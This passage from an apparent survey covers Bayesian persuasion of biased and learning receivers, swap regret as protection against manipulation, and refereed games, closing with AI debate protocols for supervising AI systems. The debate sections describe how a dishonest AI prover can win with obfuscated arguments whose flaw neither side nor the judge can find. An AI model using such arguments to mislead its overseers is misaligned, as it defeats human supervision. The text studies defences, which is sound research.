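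If the sender searches for α by repeatedly halving the range of possible values, he needs about 20 tests to find it to one part in a million, and many of them may fail. In the method of Pan and colleagues, he instead begins with evidence strong enough for the most sceptical judge who can still be persuaded, and weakens it in steps until she refuses to convict. He then returns to the last level that worked and continues with smaller steps. The step size starts at 1/2 and he squares it each round, giving 1/4, 1/16, 1/256 and so on. Six rounds are enough for one part in a million, with at most one failure in each, and he loses about one conviction per failure.

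His total loss over *T* cases, compared with a sender who knew α from the start, grows only like log log *T*, and Pan and colleagues prove that no method can do better. A polynomial-time version achieves this rate for any fixed number of states and actions, if the receiver has a single best action under her prior and breaks ties suitably. The sender has to know her prior and payoffs. If he knows neither α nor her prior, his loss must grow at least like log *T* in some problems.

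Persuasion never leaves this receiver worse off on average than no information. Suppose a signal makes her abandon the action she would have taken under her prior. The gain she expects from switching is a weighted average of the true expected gain given the signal and the expected gain under the prior. The gain under the prior cannot be positive, because the old action was best under it. She switches only if the average is at least zero, so the true gain must be too. She may still keep the old action when switching would be better.

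This protection depends on α being at most 1. A judge who overreacted to evidence, with α = 1.25, would convict at a posterior of 46%. The prosecutor would win 65 convictions per 100 cases, and the judge would reach the right verdict in only 65 of the 100, compared with 70 if she ignored him.

Whether a biased receiver is better off when the sender knows her bias depends on how strong the bias is. Pan and colleagues give an example that can be applied to an investor and a broker. Of 100 projects, 10 will succeed. A small stake earns the investor 4 if the project succeeds and loses her 1 if it fails, while a large stake earns her 54 or loses her 51. The broker's commission is 2 on a small stake and 10 on a large one. If he thinks she is a perfect Bayesian, he recommends the 10 good projects and 10 bad ones, a mix that would be just good enough for her to take large stakes.

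An investor with α = 0.2 finds that recommendation too weak to act on and earns nothing. If the broker knew her bias, he would recommend the good projects and only about 7 bad ones, and she would take small stakes and earn 33 in total. An investor with α = 1/3 takes small stakes in all 20 projects when the broker misjudges her, and earns 30. If the broker knew her bias, he would recommend 15 bad projects along with the good ones, because she would accept weaker evidence for a small stake, and she would earn 25.

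## Receivers who learn from repeated interaction

In Probine and colleagues' model, the receiver learned from past cases what each signal meant, but the sender used the same scheme in every round. If the sender can change his scheme without telling her, he can exploit her reliance on the past.

Lin and Chen (2024), in *Generalized Principal-Agent Problem with a Learning Agent*, model a receiver who learns from repeated interaction. In each round she decides how to respond to every possible signal, using only the record of earlier rounds. The sender then chooses a scheme, observes the state and sends a signal. The receiver acts and learns at least her payoff. She never sees the scheme and does not need to know the prior. The sender does not commit to a scheme, so in this model Bayesian persuasion does not differ from cheap talk.

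### Regret and swap regret

A learner's regret is how much more she would have earned by playing one fixed action throughout. Her swap regret is how much more she would have earned by replacing each action she played with another chosen for that action. Suppose an investor hears the same signal three times and chooses among three funds, which pay as follows:

| Round | Fund X | Fund Y | Fund Z | Her choice |
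|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 2 | 0 | X |
| 2 | 0 | 2 | 0 | Y |
| 3 | 0 | 0 | 1 | Z |

She earns 4. Holding Y throughout would also have earned 4, and holding X or Z throughout would have earned only 1, so her regret is zero. But if she had bought Y every time she bought X, she would have earned 5, so her swap regret is 1.

When there are several signals, the comparison allows a different fixed action after each one. A learning rule is no-regret if, whatever the sender does, its expected regret grows more slowly than the number of rounds, *T*, so that average regret per round approaches zero. A no-swap-regret rule meets the same condition for swap regret. A receiver can get either guarantee by running a separate copy of a standard rule for each signal. With *n* actions and *k* signals, this limits her regret to the order of √(*nkT*) and her swap regret to the order of *n*√(*kT*). With ten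 actions, it therefore takes about ten times as many rounds to guarantee the same average for swap regret as for regret.

With only two actions, low regret implies low swap regret. Deng, Schneider and Sivan (2019), in *Strategizing against No-regret Learners*, point out that the gain from swapping the two actions equals the gain from always playing the first plus the gain from always playing the second, so if both of those are small, the gain from swapping is small too. A judge with two verdicts who runs a no-regret rule separately for each kind of report therefore has low swap regret as well.

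Many popular no-regret rules are also mean-based. For each signal, the receiver keeps a running total of what every action would have earned so far. Her rule is mean-based if she plays an action with probability less than γ whenever its total trails another's by more than γ*T*, where γ shrinks to zero as *T* grows. She therefore almost always picks an action whose total is at or near the highest. Exponential weights, for example, makes an action's probability grow exponentially with its total. In a version that Chen and Lin describe, with three actions and 1,000 rounds, an action whose total is 100 ahead of another's is more than 27 times as likely to be played.

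### What a consistent sender can count on

The prosecutor can use the same scheme in every case and wait for the judge to learn what his reports mean. Lin and Chen analyse this by reducing the repeated problem to a single meeting. How often the judge takes each action after each signal, over all rounds, describes a way of responding to the scheme in one meeting. The amount by which that response falls short of the best one is exactly her average regret. A learner with an average regret of 0.01 is therefore equivalent to a receiver who knows the scheme and loses at most 0.01 on average through poor choices. The careless judge of the previous section could lose up to a fixed amount after every report, whereas the learning judge's losses are limited only on average, so they can all come from a few large mistakes.

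Let *U*\* be the classical optimum, Reg the bound on the receiver's regret, *B* the largest absolute value of the sender's payoff and *p*₀ the prior probability of the least likely state. Let *G* be a margin such that, for every action, some belief makes that action better for the receiver than all others by at least *G*. Lin and Chen prove that the sender can secure an average payoff of at least

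*U*\* − 4*B* · √((1 + 2/*p*₀)/*G*) · √(Reg/*T*)

with one fixed scheme, provided that the average regret is below *Gp*₀/2. He has to know the bound on her regret but not her learning rule.

A positive *G* exists if no action is weakly dominated, meaning that no other action, or random mixture of other actions, is at least as good for the receiver in every state. This condition is weaker than the one in Chen and Lin's earlier paper. It allows for an investor who holds bonds only when she is unsure which share will rise.

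In the courtroom, *B* and *G* are both 1 and *p*₀ is 0.3. With an average regret of 0.01, the formula allows a loss of more than 100 percentage points, so it is uninformative. A direct calculation shows that the prosecutor should aim for a posterior of about 57%, which guarantees him at least 45.5 convictions in 100 however the judge distributes her mistakes. With an average regret of 0.0001, he gets at least 58.5. The loss shrinks with the square root of the regret, and Lin and Chen show that it cannot shrink faster. For any sender strategy, there is a learner against whom it does no better than the single-meeting guarantee at half her regret bound. For the judge with an average regret of 0.01, that is 49.5 convictions in 100.

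When the judge learns from past cases, the prosecutor no longer needs a way to commit to his scheme, as long as he sticks to it. If he called every defendant guilty, she would learn that convicting after such reports is wrong 70% of the time and would stop. By following his scheme, he can get as close as he likes to a 60% conviction rate as the number of cases grows.

### Building up trust in a signal and spending it

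A sender can sometimes do much better by being consistent for a while and then changing his scheme. Lin and Chen prove this with a problem that can be told as a story about an analyst and an investor. Each day the market rises or falls with equal probability. Shares earn the investor 1 if it rises and lose her 1 if it falls. A hedge earns 0.1 if the market falls and loses 1 if it rises, and cash always earns nothing. The analyst, who knows what the market will do, has an odd side bet. He gains 2 if she holds cash on a rising day, loses 2 if she holds cash on a falling day, and otherwise gets nothing. (The table of payoffs in the paper also has him losing 2 when she holds shares on a falling day, but the proof requires that to be zero.)

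The analyst cannot profit on average against an ideal Bayesian investor. She buys shares whenever she thinks a rise is more likely than a fall. If she holds cash, a rise is therefore at most as likely as a fall, so his bet on a rise does not make money on average.

Now suppose that the receiver follows the record and meets the analyst on 4,000 days, with equal numbers of rises and falls in each half. For the first 2,000 days, the analyst sends a red signal when the market will fall and a green one when it will rise. The receiver learns to hedge after red and buy shares after green. She earns 100 from hedging and 1,000 from shares, and the analyst earns nothing.

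On day 2,001 he reverses the colours, so red now means a rise and green a fall. The table shows what each choice would have earned in total after each signal:

| | Hedge | Shares | Cash |
|---|---|---|---|
| Red, after day 2,000 | 100 | −1,000 | 0 |
| Red, after day 4,000 | −900 | 0 | 0 |
| Green, after day 2,000 | −1,000 | 1,000 | 0 |
| Green, after day 4,000 | −900 | 0 | 0 |

The hedge now loses 1 on each red day, so its total falls from 100 to zero over the next 100 red days, and she gives it up. Shares would now earn 1 on each red day, but their total starts at −1,000 and takes 1,000 red days to recover. Cash has the best record for the remaining 900 red days, so she holds it while the market rises, and the analyst earns 2 each time, or 1,800 in total.

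After green, shares start with a total of 1,000 and lose 1 each time. They stay ahead of cash until the end, so she buys them on 1,000 falling days and loses everything they had earned her. The analyst earns nothing from these days, but he needs them, because if he sent red on falling days, the red record would never favour cash on rising days only.

The sender averages 0.45 a day, compared with zero against an ideal Bayesian. A real mean-based rule wavers when two totals are close, but these periods become a negligible share of the days as their number grows. Lin and Chen's version makes the hedge's gain very small, which brings the sender's average close to 1/2.

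The investor ends with a total of zero and has no regret. After red she earned zero, and neither always holding shares nor always holding cash would have earned more. The same is true after green. Her regret therefore does not reveal this kind of manipulation. But her swap regret is 900, because shares would have earned 900 on the 900 red days when she held cash. The no-regret guarantee does ensure that she does no worse than if she had ignored the analyst and always held cash.

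Chen and Lin's 2023 paper gives a simpler way to exploit a receiver who relies on past frequencies. The state is good or bad with equal probability. The receiver wants to name it correctly, and the sender wants her to be wrong. After each signal, she names the state that has accompanied that signal more often, and guesses if the two are tied. The sender uses signal A only for alternating states, starting with good, and signal B the rest of the time. When A accompanies a good state, the two states are tied, so she guesses. When A accompanies a bad state, good is one ahead, so she is wrong. He wins three-quarters of the A rounds and half of the B rounds. He sends each signal half the time, so he wins 5/8 overall, compared with 1/2 against an ideal Bayesian.

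This receiver is not a no-regret learner. After the alternating signal she is right a quarter of the time, but she would be right half the time if she always named the same state. No deterministic rule guarantees no regret against every sequence. Exponential weights avoids her problem because a lead of one barely changes its probabilities. The investor's problem is harder to avoid because the analyst exploits the large leads that a long and honest record has built.

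### Why low swap regret protects the receiver

A receiver with low swap regret gives the sender almost nothing beyond the classical optimum. Lin and Chen prove that the sender's average payoff is at most

*U*\* + 2*B* · (1 + 2/*p*₀) · (1/*G*) · (SReg/*T*),

where SReg is the bound on her swap regret, under the same conditions as before. This holds even if he knows her learning rule, sees her current probabilities before choosing his scheme, and changes the scheme in every round.

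The proof treats each combination of a signal and the receiver's response as if it were a signal of its own. In the investor's case there are three combinations:

- red and hedge, on 1,000 falling and 100 rising days;
- red and cash, on 900 rising days;
- green and shares, on 1,000 rising and 1,000 falling days.

Over the 4,000 days, the analyst's changing schemes amount to a single scheme that sends these three signals with these frequencies. A receiver whose swap regret is low could not have gained much by responding differently to any of them, so she responds almost optimally to that single scheme, and the sender can get little more from it than the classical optimum. The investor fails the test, because she would have gained 900 by buying shares whenever her rule told her to hold cash. (The ceiling on what unreadable signals can achieve rests on the same step.)

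Ordinary regret is not enough because it compares the investor only with someone who responds to red the same way on all 2,000 red days. If the analyst's scheme never changed, the 900 cash days would be typical red days and the two tests would give the same result.

For a judge with an average swap regret of 0.01, the formula gives an upper bound of about 75 convictions in 100, but a direct calculation gives 61. At worst, the same judge gives the prosecutor 45.5, so her mistakes can reduce his payoff much more than they can increase it. Lin and Chen explain that a receiver whose average loss is δ may make mistakes that lose her about √δ each on a fraction √δ of occasions, and each can deprive the sender of his whole payoff. When her mistakes favour the sender, he gains only in proportion to δ. Both limits approach the classical optimum as the number of rounds grows. A receiver who only keeps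 tallies, but keeps them separately for each action she has taken, gives the sender the same long-run payoff as an ideal Bayesian.

The investor also needs little computation to get this protection. Deng and colleagues note that a known construction turns any no-regret rule into a no-swap-regret one, so the sender's advantage comes from the investor's choice of rule, not from any hard computation. But the investor is protected only if she has no private information. Lin and Chen cite work on auctions and other games in which a designer can exploit a privately informed learner even if she has no swap regret.

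### Sellers, leaders and agents without a prior

The idea of taking advantage of a learner comes from auctions. *Selling to a No-Regret Buyer* (Braverman, Mao and colleagues, 2017) studies a seller who offers one item in every round to the same buyer, who chooses her bids with a no-regret rule. Her value for the item is drawn afresh each round. Suppose it is 40 or 80 cents with equal probability. With a fixed price, the seller can earn at most 40 cents a round on average, either by selling every time at 40 or half the time at 80. But if the buyer's rule is mean-based, the seller can earn close to 60 cents a round, her full average value for the item.

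The seller exploits the buyer's learning much as the analyst does. Early on, he gives the item away, and the buyer learns that high bids win and cost nothing. Towards the end he charges high prices, but she keeps bidding high because high bids have done well in the past. Braverman and colleagues coined the term "mean-based" for learning rules that can be exploited this way. They also construct a no-regret rule against which the seller can earn no more than he would by charging the best fixed price.

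The trick relies on persuading the buyer to bid more than the item is worth to her. If she refuses, and the seller uses auctions in which overbidding never benefits her, his best strategy is to make her pay her bid and to lower the minimum bid over time. This can still earn him many times as much as the best fixed price. Cai, Weinberg and colleagues (2023), in *Selling to Multiple No-Regret Buyers*, show that a seller can also extract the full value when several mean-based buyers compete. There is some evidence that bidders learn in this way. Braverman and colleagues cite an empirical study that found most bidding on Bing consistent with no-regret learning.

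Deng and colleagues extended the analysis from auctions to games in general. Their benchmark, which corresponds to the classical optimum in persuasion, is the Stackelberg value, the most that a leader can earn by announcing a strategy to which the other player then gives her best reply. Against any no-regret learner, the leader can secure almost this value if none of her actions is weakly dominated. He cannot exceed it if she has no swap regret, if she has only two actions, or if the two players' payoffs always add up to the same amount. If she has three actions and uses a mean-based rule, he can exceed it in some games. He can then plan his moves as a path through the possible values of her totals, the payoffs that each of her actions would have earned so far, because these almost determine what she does next. Deng and colleagues left open how to compute the best path, and whether it is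 computable.

With more than one learner, the leader is no longer guaranteed the Stackelberg value. *Playing against no-regret players* (2022) gives an example with two learners in which he earns strictly less. The learners may not settle on the equilibrium he would have chosen for them, and their play may be correlated. He can still secure a lower benchmark that allows for such correlation.

Camara, Jason Hartline and Aleck Johnsen, in *Mechanisms for a No-Regret Agent* (2020), dispensed with the prior by assuming that the agent learns with low regret, not that she knows the odds. The designer and the agent need not share any beliefs, and the states can follow any sequence instead of being drawn from a fixed distribution. Unlike Lin and Chen's sender, their designer can commit to his policy.

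### Which learning rules are safe

In normal-form games with finitely many actions, a learning rule is safe from manipulation, meaning that no opponent can gain substantially more than the Stackelberg value against it, exactly when its swap regret grows more slowly than the number of rounds. *Swap Regret and Correlated Equilibria Beyond Normal-Form Games* (Arunachaleswaran, Collina and colleagues, 2025) extends this result to games where players have private information or move several times in sequence.

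In such games it is not obvious what to swap. Suppose a buyer plans one bid for high-value days and another for low-value days, and the record shows that each bid was aggressive half the time. She might have alternated between bidding aggressively on both kinds of day and bidding cautiously on both. Or she might have alternated between bidding aggressively only on high-value days and bidding aggressively only on low-value days. Replacing one whole plan with another has different effects in the two cases, and researchers have proposed several definitions of swap regret that resolve this differently. Some protect the learner but seem too hard to minimise, while others are easy to minimise but it is unclear how well they protect her.

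Arunachaleswaran and colleagues take the average joint play of the two sides and consider every way of splitting it into episodes in which each side plays a fixed mixture. For each split, they calculate how much the learner would gain by giving her best reply in every episode. Her profile swap regret is the smallest such gain over all splits. They prove that a rule is safe exactly when profile swap regret grows more slowly than *T*.

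Computing the profile swap regret from a record of play is NP-hard, but Arunachaleswaran and colleagues give a polynomial-time rule that keeps it at most on the order of √*T*. A receiver who uses this rule can therefore be sure that nobody is exploiting her much, even if she can't compute how much she has lost so far.

*Pareto-Optimal Algorithms for Learning in Games* (2024) points out that in some games both sides do better if the learner uses a rule her opponent can manipulate than if she uses one he can't. It also matters whether the opponent already knows her payoffs. According to *Is Learning in Games Good for the Learners?* (2023), in some games an opponent who doesn't know them can find his best strategy in polynomially many rounds against any no-swap-regret learner, but needs exponentially many against a mean-based one. A mean-based learner responds to the whole history of play, so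 an opponent who wants to test a new strategy may have to play it long enough to outweigh everything before it. If the first test takes one round and each later test takes twice as long as the one before, 20 tests take about a million rounds.

### Senders who have to learn about the receiver

In online Bayesian persuasion, which Castiglioni and co-authors introduced in 2020, the sender meets a receiver in each round without knowing her payoffs. She is an ideal Bayesian and has one of a known list of types, which can arrive in any order. The sender commits to a scheme in each round, and his regret is the total payoff of the best single scheme in hindsight minus his own. If he sees only the receivers' actions, the 2020 method has regret of order *T* to the power 4/5. *Optimal Rates and Efficient Algorithms for Online Bayesian Persuasion* (Bernasconi, Celli and colleagues, 2023) reduces this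 to order √*T*, which is the best possible. Over a million rounds, ignoring constants and logarithms, this lowers regret from about 63,000 to 1,000.

The difficulty is the running time. If a method took polynomial time per round and its average regret fell to zero, the sender could run it on simulated receivers whose types occur with known frequencies and soon do almost as well as the best single scheme for that audience. But finding a scheme that good is the billboard problem from earlier, which is NP-hard. Bernasconi and colleagues avoid this problem by using a menu of schemes, as the adviser did, and achieve regret of order √*T* in polynomial time per round.

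*Online Bayesian Persuasion Without a Clue* (Bacchiocchi, Castiglioni and colleagues, 2024) studies a sender who knows neither the prior nor the receiver's payoffs, both of which stay fixed. His regret is still only of order √*T*, and no method can achieve a lower order. In the courtroom, the judge convicts if the report is at least 7/3 times as likely for a guilty defendant as for an innocent one. A prosecutor can find this ratio by varying his scheme and watching her verdicts, without learning that 30% of defendants are guilty or how she weighs the two kinds of error. He has to find such boundaries exactly, because a tiny mistake can change her action.

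A sender who doesn't know the prior can estimate it from the states he sees, but his loss is then at least of order √*T* because of sampling error. *Learning to Design Information* (2026) shows that he can reduce the loss to order (log *T*)² by inferring the receiver's belief from her actions. Each action reveals which side of a threshold her belief is on, so he can choose signals that narrow it down quickly.

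*Learning to Persuade Privately Informed Receivers*, from July 2026, gives the receiver a source of information that the sender cannot see, such as a review site that a customer reads before buying. The receiver has two actions, and the sender knows her payoffs and the prior but not what her other source reveals. He can learn about that source from her actions, as in the earlier example of the police laboratory. The judge convicts after a match if the prosecutor's report alone makes the probability of guilt at least 25%, and without a match if it makes it at least 75%. As the prosecutor strengthens his report, the conviction rate for guilty defendants jumps from zero to 75% at the lower threshold and to 100% at the upper one, while the rate for innocent defendants jumps from zero to 25% and then to 100%. He can work out the laboratory's accuracy from the thresholds and the sizes of the jumps.

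With many states, the other source can divide the receiver's possible beliefs into exponentially many regions. But the sender needs to test only beliefs along a single line, where each of the receiver's private signals causes at most one jump. He therefore needs only polynomially many test rounds, and his regret is on the order of *T*^(3/4), provided that no region is too small to find. Computing the scheme he uses after the tests still takes exponential time.

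## A polynomial-time referee and two opposed provers

A receiver who learns from many rounds can protect herself without knowing the sender's scheme. Complexity theorists protect a receiver who sees each question only once by giving her two senders who want opposite answers. The receiver is a polynomial-time referee, and the senders are provers. For each question, Alice argues that the answer is yes and Bob argues that it is no.

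Under the standard definition, as Watrous (2008) gives it in *Quantum Computational Complexity*, if the answer is yes, Alice must have a strategy that makes the referee accept with probability at least 2/3, whatever Bob does. If the answer is no, Bob must have a strategy that makes the referee reject with probability at least 2/3, whatever Alice does. If the referee repeats the game 101 times and goes with the majority, the probability of error is less than 1 in 1,000.

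### A rule instead of a belief

The judge in the courtroom example starts out believing the defendant has a 30% chance of being guilty, but the referee has no prior. The referee has to be right with high probability on each question, so nobody has to estimate how often each kind of question comes up. Acquitting everyone, which is the judge's best policy without evidence, fails this standard because it is wrong about every guilty defendant.

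The order of commitment is also reversed. The prosecutor announces his scheme, and the judge picks her best verdict after seeing the report. The referee instead fixes her decision rule before the provers speak, much as an employer can announce which certificates it will accept. Her rule can penalize anything a prover does, so one who refuses to answer or contradicts himself loses. She only has to apply the rule to the messages, so she never has to work out what they imply about the state, which is the computation that Ann and the auditor could not do.

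The judge responds to one scheme, which she knows, while the referee's rule has to work against every strategy a liar could use. The rule gives the referee correct answers without requiring a prior or trust in either prover, and a liar gains nothing from skill. If the honest prover always wins, she has no reason to abandon the rule afterwards. But she depends on that prover's skill. If he cannot find the flaw in a false argument, the rule makes her accept it, even if she has good reasons of her own to doubt it.

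### One path through a million

Suppose Alice and Bob take turns choosing left or right, starting with Alice, for 20 choices in total. The game can go 2²⁰ = 1,048,576 ways, each ending at a leaf of the game tree labeled yes or no. The referee can quickly compute the label of any one leaf. Alice wins if the label is yes, and otherwise Bob wins. The question is whether Alice can force a win.

Anyone with enough time can work backwards from the leaves to find whether Alice can win. A position where Alice chooses is winning for her if at least one of the two positions that can come next is, and a position where Bob chooses is winning for her only if both are. A written proof that she can win would have to give her reply to everything Bob might do. Bob's ten choices can go 1,024 ways, so the proof would cover that many leaves. With 200 choices in the game, half of them Bob's, it would cover 2¹⁰⁰.

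If Bob makes his own choices, Alice only has to play against him. The referee follows the 20 choices and checks the one leaf where they end. Either Alice or Bob can force a win, so under perfect play the prover who told the truth wins.

The leaf reached is a poor guide to the right answer if the players are weak. Suppose a leaf is labelled no only if Bob went left all ten times. Bob can force a win, so the right answer is no, but if he tossed coins he would win only one game in 1,024 on average. Irving, Christiano and Amodei (2018) proposed debate as a way to supervise AI systems in *AI safety via debate*. They compare the referee to an amateur watching two Go professionals play. The amateur cannot judge the moves but can count the score at the end, and the winner is probably the better player.

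### Why public debate reaches PSPACE

PSPACE is the class of problems that a computer can solve with a polynomial amount of memory, even if it needs exponential time. It contains every problem that a public debate can settle, because a computer can explore the tree one path at a time. In the example, the computer visits up to a million leaves but only has to remember its current path and what it has learned about the 20 positions on that path.

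Debate can also settle every problem in PSPACE. Take a program with 100 bits of memory. The memory has 2¹⁰⁰ possible contents, so the program either stops within 2¹⁰⁰ steps or repeats itself forever. Alice claims that it ends by printing yes. She writes down what she says the memory will hold halfway through, and Bob says which half of the run he disputes. They repeat this on the disputed half. After 100 rounds they disagree about a single step, which the referee carries out. If Alice's claim is false, her claim about at least one of the two halves is false at every stage, whatever bits she writes down, so Bob always has something to dispute.

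The auditor with 60 invoices could use the same method to get an exact answer instead of an estimate. Suppose there are only three invoices, for $600,000, $500,000 and $300,000, and the question is how many of the eight possible sets of false invoices total more than a million dollars. The true number is two, but Alice claims three.

1. Alice has to split her count according to whether the $600,000 invoice is false. She says three sets if it is and none if it isn't. Bob disputes the three.
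2. She splits the three by the $500,000 invoice, claiming two sets if it is false and one if it is genuine. Bob disputes the one.
3. She says that this one consists of the $600,000 and $300,000 invoices. The referee adds them up, gets $900,000, and rules for Bob.

With 60 invoices there are about 10¹⁸ sets of invoices, but the debate takes 60 rounds. The referee only has to check that each split adds up and then total one set. Irving and colleagues count prime numbers in the same way.

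The number of turns determines which problems the referee can settle. Without provers, she can settle the problems in P, which are solvable in polynomial time. With one prover who shows her a solution, she can settle the problems in NP. A second prover lets her settle questions about the best of many options. For example, if Alice names a holiday destination and Bob may name a better one, a traveller who can compare any two destinations ends up with the best. Each further turn is thought to add harder problems, and polynomially many turns give PSPACE.

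Li, Xun and colleagues (2026), in *How to Have a Sensitive Debate*, trace the idea to a 1981 paper by Ashok Chandra, Dexter Kozen and Larry Stockmeyer on alternating machines, whose steps switch between two opposed players. Irving and colleagues later applied it to AI training by replacing the referee with a human judge and having two AI systems learn to win debates against each other, in the hope that honest arguments win. They present the theorem only as an analogy, because whether lying to a person is harder than refuting a lie is an empirical question.

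### Private questions and exponential time

In all these debates, each prover hears everything the other says. As in chess, a player can evaluate a position without knowing what would have happened in any other. If the referee questions each prover in private, the game becomes more like poker. A player's best move then depends on how he would play in other situations that look the same to him, so a computer cannot solve the game one path at a time. It can use a linear program that covers the whole game, but the program has exponentially many unknowns.

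EXP is the class of problems solvable in exponential time, and most researchers believe it is larger than PSPACE. Chen, McCauley and Singh (2015), in *Rational Proofs with Multiple Provers*, credit Uriel Feige and Joe Kilian with showing that refereed games with polynomially many rounds decide exactly the problems in EXP. With a single round, such games can decide only problems in PSPACE.

The midpoint method fails for EXP because a program that runs for exponential time can fill an exponentially long memory, which Alice could never write down. The referee therefore has to test a record that is too long for anyone to send. Watrous notes that the proof uses arithmetization, which turns statements about a calculation into statements about polynomials. Two different polynomials of low degree disagree at almost every point. For example, suppose the coefficients are a record of a million numbers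 and the arithmetic is modulo a prime near 10¹². Two different records then give the same value at fewer than a million of the trillion or so possible points, so checking one random point almost always exposes a false record. The point must be kept secret because a liar who knew it in advance could prepare a false record that agrees with the true one there.

### How little the referee has to read

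A polynomial-time computation can still take far more time than a person can spare. Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues (2026), in *Debate is efficient with your time*, count only the bits of the question and transcript that the referee reads. A problem's debate query complexity is the smallest number of bits she can read and still judge correctly, whatever the lying prover does.

The main tool is to divide the work between the two provers. Suppose a circuit of *s* gates answers the question, where each gate combines two bits into one. Alice writes down the output of every gate, and Bob names one gate whose output doesn't follow from its inputs. (If Alice's figures lead to the answer Bob wants, he names the last gate.) The referee reads log₂ *s* bits to learn which gate Bob means, then Alice's values for that gate's output and its two inputs. She reads log₂ *s* + 3 bits in all, or 23 for a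 circuit of about a million gates.

The same method can shorten the referee's own work in any public debate. After the debate, Alice writes out every step the referee would take to decide who won, and Bob points to a wrong one. Brown-Cohen and colleagues use this to prove that the problems debate can decide efficiently are exactly those that need O(log *n*) queries, where *n* is the length of the question. (The exact class is PSPACE/poly, which also allows a short helper string, prepared in advance for each length of question.)

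No protocol can do much better. If the referee reads ℓ bits and uses each one to decide where to look next, there are fewer than 2^ℓ places she could ever look. If the answer to a million-bit question depends on every bit, those places must include all million bits, so she needs about 20 queries. Tossing coins saves her at most about three queries if she may err up to a third of the time.

The number of queries that Brown-Cohen and colleagues' method needs depends on the length of the referee's original calculation. For a million-bit question, their formula gives 43 queries if the calculation takes *n*² gates and 63 if it takes *n*³. They conclude that such a question takes only around 20 queries, however complex the problem, but that figure is the minimum. Each query reads a single bit of a transcript whose layout the referee knows, so the count is little guide to how long a person would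 need to judge an argument in prose. The provers in this result are all-powerful, and Alice has to write out every step that the referee skips.

### Flaws that neither side can find

Real provers also have limited computing power, so the honest one may fail. Beth Barnes described this problem in 2020 as "obfuscated arguments", false arguments whose flaw neither side can find. *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2026) illustrates it with prime numbers.

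Alice claims that a 600-digit number is prime, but it is the product of two 300-digit primes. A standard test quickly shows that the number is not prime but doesn't reveal the factors, and nobody knows a fast way to find them. Alice divides the possible factors up to the number's square root into 100 ranges and claims that each contains no factor. One of these claims is false, and Bob has to say which. When he picks a range, she divides it into 100 again. Reaching a single candidate takes about 150 rounds, and if Bob guesses each time, he has one chance in 10³⁰⁰ of ending at the factor.

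Both provers know that Alice's argument has a flaw, but the rule makes the referee accept it. The same kind of problem that hid the truth in the prosecutor's sealed filing hides this flaw. This does not contradict the theorem about PSPACE, because an all-powerful Bob would find the factor. Here, the referee could also run the test herself, but the danger is in questions for which she has no such test. Barnes saw arguments like Alice's arise in experiments without anyone planning them.

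### Writing out the whole argument

*Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras, 2023) avoids such arguments by requiring Alice to write out every step. It treats human judgement as a black box that answers questions but cannot be inspected. Suppose a model drafts a contract of 10,000 clauses, and checking it carefully would take one human judgement per clause. Alice sets out her reasoning on every clause, Bob names one he thinks is wrong, and a person judges only that clause.

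Every step is written out and easy to check, so any flaw can be found. Alice cannot claim that a range of 10²⁹⁸ candidates contains no factor without writing out each division. If a full human check would take *T* steps, the honest prover has to do on the order of *T* log *T* work, while the number of human judgements stays constant as *T* grows. The honest prover wins even if the liar has unlimited computing power.

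There is also a version for questions on which human judgements vary. Suppose the provers debate a review of studies on caffeine and learning, and Alice leaves out a study because of a flaw in its method. She has to say what share of human raters would agree, perhaps three-quarters. Each prover then supplies a random number, and the sum determines whether the review treats the study as flawed, so neither prover can bias the result. If Bob disputes her estimate, the referee asks actual raters and rules for Alice if their answers come close enough to it.

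The number of judgements required from raters grows with *K*², where *K* is a constant that measures how much the final answer can shift if every judgement shifts a little. *K* can be as large as the number of steps. Even with *K* = 1, the constants in the published protocol call for about 20 million judgements. The proof is not optimised to keep these constants small, but the example shows that a constant number of judgements can still be large.

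The referee therefore has to judge one step, or sample opinions about it. The honest prover must be able to predict human judgement accurately and lay out an argument that a person could check in full, given enough time. Many hard questions may have no such argument of manageable length.

### Estimating where the flaw might be

In prover-estimator debate, which Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras introduced in 2025, Alice still breaks a claim into parts, but Bob now only has to say how likely each part is to be true, rather than find the false one. The referee assigns payoffs to the provers instead of naming a winner, and whatever Alice gains Bob loses.

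1. Alice states her answer and Bob gives his probability for yes. The referee draws an answer at random with that probability, and Alice gets a small reward if it matches hers.
2. Alice splits the claim into a few subclaims and says whether Bob's probability for the claim is too high or too low.
3. Bob gives a joint probability distribution for the subclaims. The referee draws a set of answers from it and works out what they imply for the claim. Alice gains if the result lies on the side of Bob's earlier figure that she named, and loses if it lies on the other.
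4. Alice picks a subclaim, and they repeat the process with larger stakes. In the last round, a human judgement replaces Bob's estimates.

In the factoring example, Bob says that the number is certainly not prime and that exactly one of the 100 ranges contains a factor, with each equally likely. Alice's false answer earns her nothing in the first step. She then has to find an error in the 99% probability Bob gives that a particular range contains no factor. She can't find the factor either, so she has to guess. If she picks a range at random and says that the figure is too low, she gains 0.01 in 99 cases out of 100 and loses 0.99 in the other, so on average her obfuscation earns her nothing.

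In general, Bob needs probabilities that Alice cannot distinguish from the truth, in the same sense that a polynomial-time judge cannot distinguish two codes. Brown-Cohen and colleagues prove that such probabilities exist by imagining a Bob who corrects his estimates whenever Alice could exploit a pattern in his errors. After a limited number of corrections, no exploitable pattern is left. But each correction uses the true answers, so the proof doesn't show how to build this Bob, and training would have to find him. The bound on his computation also grows as 2 to the power 3*q*, where *q* is the number of subclaims per step. That factor is about a billion for ten subclaims and more than 10⁸⁹ for 99.

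An honest Alice wins against any Bob, but she has to know the answer to every subclaim and find a stable argument. An argument is stable with constant ρ if, whenever each subclaim is wrong with probability at most ε, the conclusion is wrong with probability at most ρε. Suppose she claims, this time truthfully, that a number is prime because none of 100 ranges contains a factor. A dishonest Bob can again say that exactly one range does, with each equally likely. He is then completely wrong about the conclusion but only one percentage point off about each range, so ρ is 100. Alice gains very little by correcting such small errors.

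If she instead claims that most studies in a field support a drug, and two-thirds of them do, a quarter of the supporting studies would have to be wrong to overturn her claim, so ρ is 4. The protocol rejects some true claims because it cannot distinguish a delicate but correct argument from an obfuscated one.

The guarantee for a dishonest Alice holds on average over the questions, not for each one. It also takes Alice's strategy as given and lets Bob respond to it, as in Stackelberg games between a leader and a learner. The first version, from 2025, defined stability through conditional probabilities, and its main theorem contained an error. Three other researchers found the error and corrected it in the July 2026 version, which uses the separate probability of each subclaim.

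### Sampling the evidence

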